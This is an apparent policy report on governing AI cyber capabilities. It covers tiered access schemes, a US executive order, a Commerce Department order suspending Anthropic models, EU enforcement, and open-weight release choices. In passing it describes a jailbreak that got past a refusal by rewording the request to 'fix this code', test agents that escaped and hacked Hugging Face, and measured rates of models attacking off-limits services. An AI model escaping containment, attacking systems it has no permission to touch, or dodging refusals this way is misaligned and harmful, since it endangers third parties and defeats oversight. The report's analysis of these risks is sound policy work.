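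The model will do more for approved users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for an exploit that demonstrates a published flaw. The ordinary model refuses, but the trusted version writes it. When the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, the trusted version declines, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the most permissive model of the time, builds the attack and tries it on a local copy. Nothing in the prompt proves that the user owns the website, so OpenAI relies on vetting the user beforehand and monitoring afterwards to keep such requests legitimate.

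In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then part of a larger one called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that a request can fail because a separate screening system blocks it or because the model itself is trained to refuse it. Daybreak Blue removes the screening, and Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse less. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the same model with Blue access 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Removing the screening made almost no difference on this test, and nearly all the change came from training a different model. Blue is still useful for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, which the test does not cover.

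OpenAI controls both tiers through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. Since September, individual members have had to log in with hardware security keys, which are harder to steal remotely than passwords. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November, it first admitted only selected Red customers. Their programs must connect from approved networks by default. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user makes a high-risk request.

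OpenAI now has to monitor the model as well as the user. In July its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then built a test in which a model gets a hard task and can reach services that are easy to hack but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in none of the runs where it had safety instructions. Without them, it attacked one in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. The lower rate would still mean about 70 violations in 100,000 runs, though real work may present fewer easy targets than the test does.

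### Anthropic's three tiers

In October Anthropic adopted a broader design. It expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered a single level of access to less capable models, and moved Glasswing members into the top tier. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. "Penetration testing" means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

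| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

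Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show its purpose with a professional accreditation or a recent CVE that credits it. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted contract, report or client reference. Companies with in-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test beforehand. Running a power station doesn't qualify a company for the top tier, because most operators need to defend their systems rather than attack them.

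Applicants attest to their own security controls, which for Red Team Access include background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do, and people review activity that its automated systems flag. Some organisations that are exempt from data retention can also use the programme, so Anthropic would have fewer records to examine if one of their accounts were involved in an attack. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, election interference and physical damage.

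### Why give some defenders a head start

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown. Covid-19 overwhelmed hospitals because cases arrived faster than they could treat them, and AI could likewise produce reports of flaws faster than developers can fix them. Rushing the fixes is also dangerous. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world. A few months' warning lets developers test patches properly before attackers have the same tools.

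This case is strongest for software that many people share. It is also time-limited, because open-weight models soon catch up. Ee and Kraprayoon assumed a lag of about eight months, and AISI later estimated only four to seven. Ee and Kraprayoon also concede that restricting access keeps useful models from the public and makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about them.

Waiting can also leave defenders unprepared. If developers withhold a capability from nearly all of them and a hostile state then builds or steals an equivalent, those defenders will face it without having practised with anything like it.

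### Who benefits, who is left out and who decides

Glasswing's launch group consisted mainly of large American technology companies, including security firms that compete with smaller ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), access to models has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of competitive advantage in security. The argument for starting with large companies is that they make the software everyone else depends on, so helping Microsoft or the Linux Foundation first may protect a small business sooner than helping the business itself. That justifies helping them fix shared products, but not giving them a lasting advantage in selling security services.

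Developers have started to let approved firms use the models to help their customers. In June OpenAI barred members of its access programme from passing access on to their customers. By August it was letting Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build the models into products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic allows approved firms to do security work for clients as long as the clients receive only finished results and never use the model. Customers of these firms get help without applying for access, but they depend on a supplier that the AI developer has chosen.

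Independent researchers had a stronger complaint about Glasswing, because its members were organisations. Anthropic has since opened Defense Access to individuals, including maintainers and people who find flaws for rewards. But individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, the tier for building the exploits they may need to convince a maintainer. The reason for this rule is that a lone applicant has no employer to supervise the work or control the devices. OpenAI accepts individuals in both of its tiers, which suggests that vetting them is possible, but it has published too little about misuse in the programme to show how safe this approach is.

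A more basic objection is that private companies are deciding who gets protection. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion, and a rejected applicant's main recourse is to apply again after seven days. The companies can reply that they know their models best and can act faster than a regulator. They have also published fairly detailed criteria, and Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. Until such a body exists, developers could at least publish how many applicants they reject, by type and country, and let someone outside the company hear appeals.

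The company that grants access may also see the work of the program's members. Johnson describes the anger when OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members with personal accounts that it would use their sessions "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared OpenAI would train competing products on their research. OpenAI later said members could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. Monitoring requires records, so a scheme should state who can read them and for what purpose.

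### Leaks and missing staff

Vetting can't guarantee that a model stays with the people a developer approved. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) supports wider access but admits that intruders can steal credentials and insiders can misuse their access. A failure becomes more likely as a scheme adds members. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an attacker into its account, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200.

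A stolen account does less damage than a stolen copy of the model because the developer can monitor, limit and shut down the account. Seat limits and short-lived credentials also help contain the damage. From 15 December, Anthropic will require stronger logins even in its lowest tier. None of these measures protects the list of unpatched flaws a member has already found. Nobody can take back a copied list, so members need to guard their findings at least as carefully as their logins.

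The last objection is that access achieves little for organisations without the staff to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon point to hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which run old systems and can't compete with banks for security experts. Hospitals also have to be sure that a new tool won't interrupt treatment. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments first pick the most exposed defenders, then fund tools built for those defenders and send engineers to install them. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support.

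This objection is largely right, but the case for early access still holds. A developer should therefore give the model itself to organisations that can use it, and reach the others through a competent supplier.

### Allies, excluded countries and shared software

Few allied members are publicly known. Anthropic said that Glasswing's June members came from more than 15 countries but did not list them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, OpenAI has proposed extending its programme to "allied democratic partners" over time. They add that allies will need tools and engineers as well as access.

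Allied access also depends on the US government. Anthropic reviews every application for its top tier with US officials, and in June a US export-control directive suspended all access to two of its models. An ally that relies on an American model for urgent security work therefore needs a fallback.

Anthropic doesn't name the countries it excludes, but the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the grounds on which it may refuse an organisation. These include the organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the capability or compels the organisation to hand over access. Chinese and Russian firms would probably struggle on all of these grounds, since Anthropic counts both states among the sponsors of serious attacks. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, which could rule out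 some firms in allied countries.

Excluding a firm from early access affects its customers in every country. The harm is limited for open-source software, because an approved defender in another country can search the code for flaws and send the maintainers a fix. For closed-source products, such as some routers, outsiders can test the finished device and report flaws, but usually only the maker can patch them.

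Suppose attackers get an equivalent open model after 120 days, and finding flaws, fixing them and installing the patches each take 30 days. A maker with access from the first day has its customers protected 30 days before attackers get the model. An excluded maker that must wait for the open model has its customers protected 90 days after attackers get it. Some of those customers may be in the countries that excluded the maker.

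This is a reason to help excluded makers fix their products, though not necessarily by giving them the model. Approved defenders can search widely used foreign products for flaws and report them privately to their makers. A maker's government might learn of a flaw before the patch is ready, so defenders have to weigh that risk against leaving users exposed.

Published patches spread much of the benefit, including to people in rival countries, because a Linux patch works the same way everywhere. But they can't fix software that only one organisation uses. Suppose an organisation has 60 flaws in shared software and 40 in its own, and attackers find each flaw with probability 0.3. If defenders find only a tenth of all the flaws, attackers have 27 they can use. An access scheme that raises discovery to 80% for the shared software alone cuts this to about 14, provided the organisation installs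 every patch, and about 11 of those are in its own software. If the organisation could search its own software equally well, the total would fall to 6.

In this example, patches from a small group can therefore do about half the work of securing the organisation without the organisation using the model itself. A scheme that relies only on these patches leaves out organisations that depend heavily on custom software, which could include banks, factories and government departments.

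### Signs that a scheme is too narrow or too loose

The clearest sign that an access scheme is too narrow is that legitimate defenders turn to an unrestricted model. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, but the services' safety systems blocked them because the evidence contained real attack commands. They instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. This account comes from Ondrejka, who works for a company that sells AI software to the military and has a declared commercial interest in the rules on access.

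OpenAI's trusted tier already covered malware analysis. Organisations could get approval before they need it, because even Anthropic's two-day target is too slow during an attack. Developers could also offer an emergency route for organisations whose identity is easy to confirm.

Other signs are long queues and frequent refusals after approval. Anthropic already says that high demand is delaying its Red Team reviews. Refusals can be common even with a model meant for advanced security work. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests.

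An access scheme is too loose if approved accounts attack systems they have no permission to test, if members share or resell access, or if attackers use flaws that members found but had not yet reported. A lack of known misuse is weak evidence of safety, because it could mean that the monitoring doesn't work. Developers can test the monitoring by asking trusted testers to break the rules from approved accounts and counting how many violations they catch. If the monitoring misses most of them, the developer should fix it before admitting more members.

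A scheme can also become too narrow when downloadable models catch up with the model it restricts. When AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, attackers could already download Kimi, so the restrictions on Mythos 5 mostly affected people who follow rules. Under IAPS's procedure, a developer should then consider moving the older model to Promote Access and keeping strict vetting for its newer ones.

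## Deciding when a government may delay or restrict a release

Access schemes leave the developer in charge of a release. A government that thinks a developer has misjudged a model's danger has four main options. It can test the model before release, if the developer agrees. It can use export controls, which restrict what companies may send or reveal to foreigners. It can require a licence, if the legislature has created one. Or it can let the release go ahead, rely on outside audits of the developer, and intervene later if something goes wrong.

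| Instrument | When it applies | Can it stop a release? | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pre-release testing | Before release | Only if the developer agrees | US framework finished in August, contents still secret in November |
| Export controls | Before or after release | Yes, immediately | The US used them on two models in June and lifted them after 18 days |
| Licence required by statute | Before release | Yes, until the developer meets the conditions | No US federal law, only early bills |
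| Outside audit with powers to intervene | Mostly after release | No, but a regulator can restrict the model later or fine the developer | The EU has the powers but has opened no formal investigation; the US has agreed audits without the powers |

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, he had pulled an earlier draft hours before its signing ceremony in May over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

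The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process for new models. The agencies first develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask during development whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides choose those partners together. The partners are meant to use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. (The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws.)

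Developers can decline to take part in any of this. Under a final clause, the section can't be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A separate article in Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new one.

In the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Some accounts, including Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), instead describe them as coming before general release.

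Delays can also use up the defenders' head start. Suppose an open-weight rival will arrive 120 days after an American developer finishes its model, whatever the release date, and trusted defenders need 90 days to find flaws, fix them and install the patches. Defenders who start on the first day finish 30 days before the rival arrives, but if they wait 30 days while only the government has the model, they finish on the day the rival arrives. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In this example, the defenders would finish 60 days after the rival arrives with a 90-day wait and 16 days before it with a 14-day wait. The wait does less harm if the government uses it to look for flaws. It also does less harm if the rival's developer is learning from the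 released model's answers, because a later release then slows the rival too.

The agencies met their August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups then called for its publication, and adds that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. In early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers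 and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments, a question that matters a great deal to bodies like AISI.

### The order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and seven weeks before the framework was due, the Commerce Department took a much stronger measure. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a consumer version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards against misuse. A researcher at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also supplies its computing power, reported a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

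Accounts of the next few hours conflict. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). By Anthropic's account, reported by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

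On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to determine its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down worldwide.

The jailbreak seems to have been modest. In CEPA's account, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, planted some new ones and asked Fable 5 for a security review. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Sacks, however, compared the danger to a cyber weapon. The government's letter gave no details that outsiders could check. Anthropic has an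 obvious interest in playing the finding down, but outsiders can test its claim about GPT-5.5.

Commerce restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Chatham House, every organisation on the list was American. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had stronger safeguards, which suggests that Commerce was relying mainly on who the users were. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

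OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the earlier June order served as an implicit threat to every other developer. Outsiders cannot show why OpenAI agreed, but refusing would have been harder two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's product.

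### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover some technical information as well as goods. It sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

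The export regulations fit a model's parameters best, because anyone who has the parameters can run their own copy. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends prompts to Anthropic's servers and gets answers back, but never receives the parameters. Lawyers disagree about whether anything has been exported in that case.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues in detail that access is not an export. Inside the United States, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and the Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Its rule on releases to foreigners exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.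 A chatbot's answers seem at least as far removed from its parameters as object code is from source code. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a foreign company can copy much of a model's skill by asking it enough questions, access does give away some of the technology. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies do this. Commerce could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed to build hacking tools. This argument is more plausible, but it supports a ban on the whole model only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop those answers, and whether they fail is the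 fact in dispute.

Another weakness of the letter was that one of the rules it cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from all countries.

On balance, the critics have the better argument about ordinary users. Commerce's case would have been stronger if it had controlled only the parameters, but that would have left the public's access untouched while restricting Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a court may never settle the question, and the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

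### What a delay gains and costs

A delay can give software makers time to patch, provided that defenders have the model in the meantime. The GPT-5.6 release roughly met this condition, because trusted partners had the model for 12 days before the public did. By contrast, the order against Anthropic took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from the people using it to find and fix flaws, while attackers could still use other models. If Anthropic is right about what GPT-5.5 could do, the order hurt defenders more than it hurt attackers.

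A stronger argument for government power is that developers earn the revenue from a release, while hospitals, banks and their customers would suffer much of the damage from an attack. Reddie observes that the companies acting as gatekeepers have commercial incentives that don't necessarily match the public's. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested vetting AI models before release "just like an FDA drug", referring to the US drug regulator. The comparison supports testing but is less helpful on timing, because a drug regulator can take years to decide, while freely downloadable AI models can match a new model in four to seven months.

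Chatham House also points out that a restriction imposed just before release does not slow development, because the company can keep training its next model. A ban on foreign access shuts out allied safety institutes, whose tests provide some of the best evidence of what these models can do.

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that other countries must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and open models, largely Chinese, that are a step behind. A European power company that builds its defences around an American model therefore has to keep a second one ready. If enough organisations avoid this problem by using Chinese models from the start, the United States will have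 less say over how they use AI, the opposite of what export controls are meant to achieve.

The lack of a published standard made all of this worse. CEPA asks who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and through what process. The government had answered none of these questions before it acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had started to depend on the model.

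Secrecy also makes it impossible for outsiders to rule out favouritism, even if officials acted purely out of concern for security. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar capabilities.

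Most of these objections concern how the government used its power. Several of the critics, including Anthropic, want it to have such a power. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

### Licences and audits

Congress could create that process by passing a law that requires a licence for the most capable models and sets the test, the deadline and the developer's rights in advance. The Center for American Progress cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of such a law. Any licensing law would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, but recommends that a licensing law include free-speech protections either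 way.

A licence also needs a test that stays useful. Models solved even AISI's hardest simulated network the first time it was used. A threshold score written into a statute could be obsolete before the first licence application, so Congress would do better to define the kind of danger and let an agency update the tests.

For now the Trump administration prefers agreements with companies. The vice president praised this approach over regulation when the White House launched its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed to the dates below, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors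 to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards for those controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model in January before the audit had produced any results, and still have met its deadlines. The accord could become more useful if the government gave it legal force, which the White House was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

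Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on transparency and risk against developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. It can also evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale in the EU, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The Commission does not approve models before release.

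The Commission has hardly used these powers yet. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about test agents that had escaped and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the law's first enforcement test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It may also struggle to make a case, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some legal experts doubt that the law covers them.

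OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so an investigation would begin five or six months later. In that time an open-weight model can catch up with a closed one. The Commission's powers are therefore better suited to changing how a company behaves over several years than to keeping a particular capability from attackers. The American export order took effect within hours, but it had none of the procedure that makes the European system predictable.

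### What a workable rule would need

A better rule would combine some of that speed with a procedure that companies and allies could know beforehand. It would start with a threshold, which could reasonably be based on the tests in the June executive order. According to Just Security, those tests could support a mandatory system. The government can publish what kind of skill triggers a restriction but keep the test questions secret so that developers don't train on them. The threshold should measure uplift, meaning how much more an attacker could achieve with the new model than with models attackers can already use. Under such a rule, Commerce would have had to show in June that the jailbroken Fable 5 could do something dangerous that GPT-5.5 could not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that assessors outside the government make this kind of finding, which would also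 make favouritism harder.

The restriction should end on a fixed date unless the government produces new evidence. A thirty-day limit would match the executive order. If officials need to act before the tests are finished, they could issue an emergency order that lapses after, say, a week unless the tests support it. There is little reason to restrict any model for longer than it takes open-weight developers to match it.

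Defenders should keep access to a model throughout any restriction. Commerce's letter of 26 June named the permitted organisations and covered their foreign staff, which shows that the government can write such an exception. But the letter came two weeks late and left out allies. Officials could agree on a list before any emergency, starting with organisations that developers have already vetted for their access schemes and adding allied testing institutes. If defenders kept the model during a 30-day restriction, the delay would not shorten their head start.

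A government that orders a developer to delay or restrict a release should publish its reasons with the order, though it need not reveal any jailbreak involved. Officials could follow the coordinated disclosure that security researchers already use, stating the type of danger and the test result immediately and releasing the details after a fix. Other developers could then check whether their own models have the same problem, which a secret letter to one company would not allow.

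Finally, the developer needs an appeal that can be decided while the restriction is still in force. Legion Legaltech's lawsuit was only a week old when Commerce lifted the order. A small panel with technical staff and security clearances could rule within days, and either side could then go to court. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to overturn a restriction. Customers should be able to appeal too, since an order against one company can disable tools that thousands of others rely on.

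Even a well-designed rule would work only on models that a company still controls. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because every copy ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. Nobody can switch off a model once its parameters are public, so a government that wants to restrict an open-weight model has to decide before the developer publishes it.

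## Slowing the spread through open models, theft and failed containment

Access schemes and release restrictions depend on the developer's control of its model. Offensive capability can escape that control if the developer publishes the model's parameters (its weights), if an outsider steals them or trains another model to imitate the original, or if the model attacks outside systems while its developer is still testing it. Measures against these routes give defenders anywhere from a few days to the full four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones.

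### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model can screen every request, close suspicious accounts and strengthen a safeguard soon after somebody finds a way around it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this for copies that people have already downloaded. A company that hosts the model for customers can add its own screening, but an attacker can choose a host that doesn't.

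Once someone has a model's parameters, the main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI notes that anyone who holds the parameters can often reverse this training easily. Attackers may not need to reverse it. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests in July. According to Martin, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused none of AISI's tasks.

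Cloud companies could still help control the use of the largest models by checking who rents the specialised chips needed to run them. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so many attackers would have to rent these chips. However, cloud companies would struggle to tell a copy of the model used by an attacker from one used by a hospital.

The hospital has good reasons to want its own copy. It can run an open model without sending data to anyone, adapt it, and rely on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. It may also save money. AISI found that on tasks both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. After Hugging Face had to use an open model to analyse its July break-in, the programmer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security.

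### Four choices before publication

A developer that plans to publish a capable model can remove some of the model's hacking skill, delay the release, let others test it first, or release it as is.

| Choice | What it does | Time it buys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove attack material before training | Makes the published model a worse hacker | Roughly two to four weeks for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Users can retrain the model |
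| Delay publication | Keeps the model behind monitoring for longer | The length of the delay, unless a rival publishes first | Needs other developers to wait too |
| Test before release | Tells defenders what is coming | None unless someone acts on the result | Testers usually can't stop a release |
| Publish freely | Gives every defender a private copy at once | None | Attackers get the same copy |

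Moonshot tried the first of these with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) that the model's hacking skill rose steadily during this extra training, although nobody was aiming for it. The company traced the rise to security content in the general training data and to security problems among the tasks the model practised on. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained with both left in.

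The comparison used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to build an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. The older K3 scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the extra training still made the model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

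These scores give a crude estimate of the time gained. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and K3.1 Pro 99 days later. If the unfiltered score had risen in a straight line between those dates, the last 9.5 points would have taken 16 days. Points near the top of a scale are usually harder to gain, so the odds of solving a task may be a fairer measure. K3 solved one task for every two it failed, the filtered model about four for every one, and the unfiltered model nearly ten for every one. If the odds had grown at a steady percentage rate, the rise from about four to nearly ten would have taken 27 days.

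Even that gain depends on what else attackers can download. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted exploits could use that model instead and Moonshot's filter would not hinder them.

Filtering has worked better in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material related to biological threats from models' training data before training. The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), the equivalent of a few thousand books. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous material that someone supplied to them. This limitation matters much more in hacking, because the most important material is the target's code, which an attacker can usually supply. A model that reads and reasons about code well can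 find mistakes in it without having studied attacks.

Moonshot also started filtering late, since K3.1 Pro builds on a model that had already learned from its own training data. Someone with the model's parameters can also retrain it on public hacking material. The Centre for the Governance of AI concludes in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that filtering open biological models slows or deters misusers but doesn't block them. AISI similarly found in October that filtering worked in open protein models, but that its effects did not necessarily survive retraining. Filtering is worth doing when it removes little useful coding ability, but a government shouldn't treat a filtered model as safe.

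Delaying a release gives defenders more time if other developers also wait. Suppose defenders would finish patching 30 days after an equivalent open model is released. If its developer waits another 60 days, defenders finish 30 days before the release. But if a rival publishes an equally good model 20 days into the delay, defenders still finish 10 days too late, and the first developer has lost customers for little benefit.

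Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own services for 12 days before publishing the parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's principle for deciding what to publish, which is that its open models should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's December tests fit that claim, as they put K3.1 Pro level with Mythos 5, which came out in June and was not Anthropic's best model.

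The principle uses the wrong comparison, though. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, so most attackers could not get it. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level on AISI's new simulated networks, so publishing it extended what attackers could freely use. A better rule would compare a new model with the best one already available for download, and require a longer wait for a larger improvement.

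The United States can't impose such a rule on Chinese developers, but China could. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. If the final rules covered general models like Kimi, they could delay open releases more than any American measure. They could also keep useful security tools from foreign defenders.

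Testing gives defenders advance warning if the results arrive in time. AISI and CAISI published a reassuring assessment of K3 a week after its launch and four days before its parameters were due. They found that it could not build a complete exploit for any of 41 known flaws, while the top American models averaged 20. AISI's assessment of K3.1 Pro would have been a useful warning, but it came out more than a month after the parameters did. Even four days' notice would not have been enough to patch anything. Developers could give testers a model a month before publishing its parameters, so that the testers could tell the makers of exposed software what to expect.

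### The case for wide release

Security researcher Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that such restrictions make everyone less safe. Saxe reasons that the effect of a new capability depends on who adopts it and how quickly. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. They also have more to gain from AI, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without it. AI tools for deceiving people have been available for several years without transforming attackers' operations.

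Saxe concludes that developers of closed models should make even the strongest hacking skills widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response. Restrictions mainly affect defenders, because attackers will mostly avoid a monitored service and can get nearly the same skills from open models a few months later.

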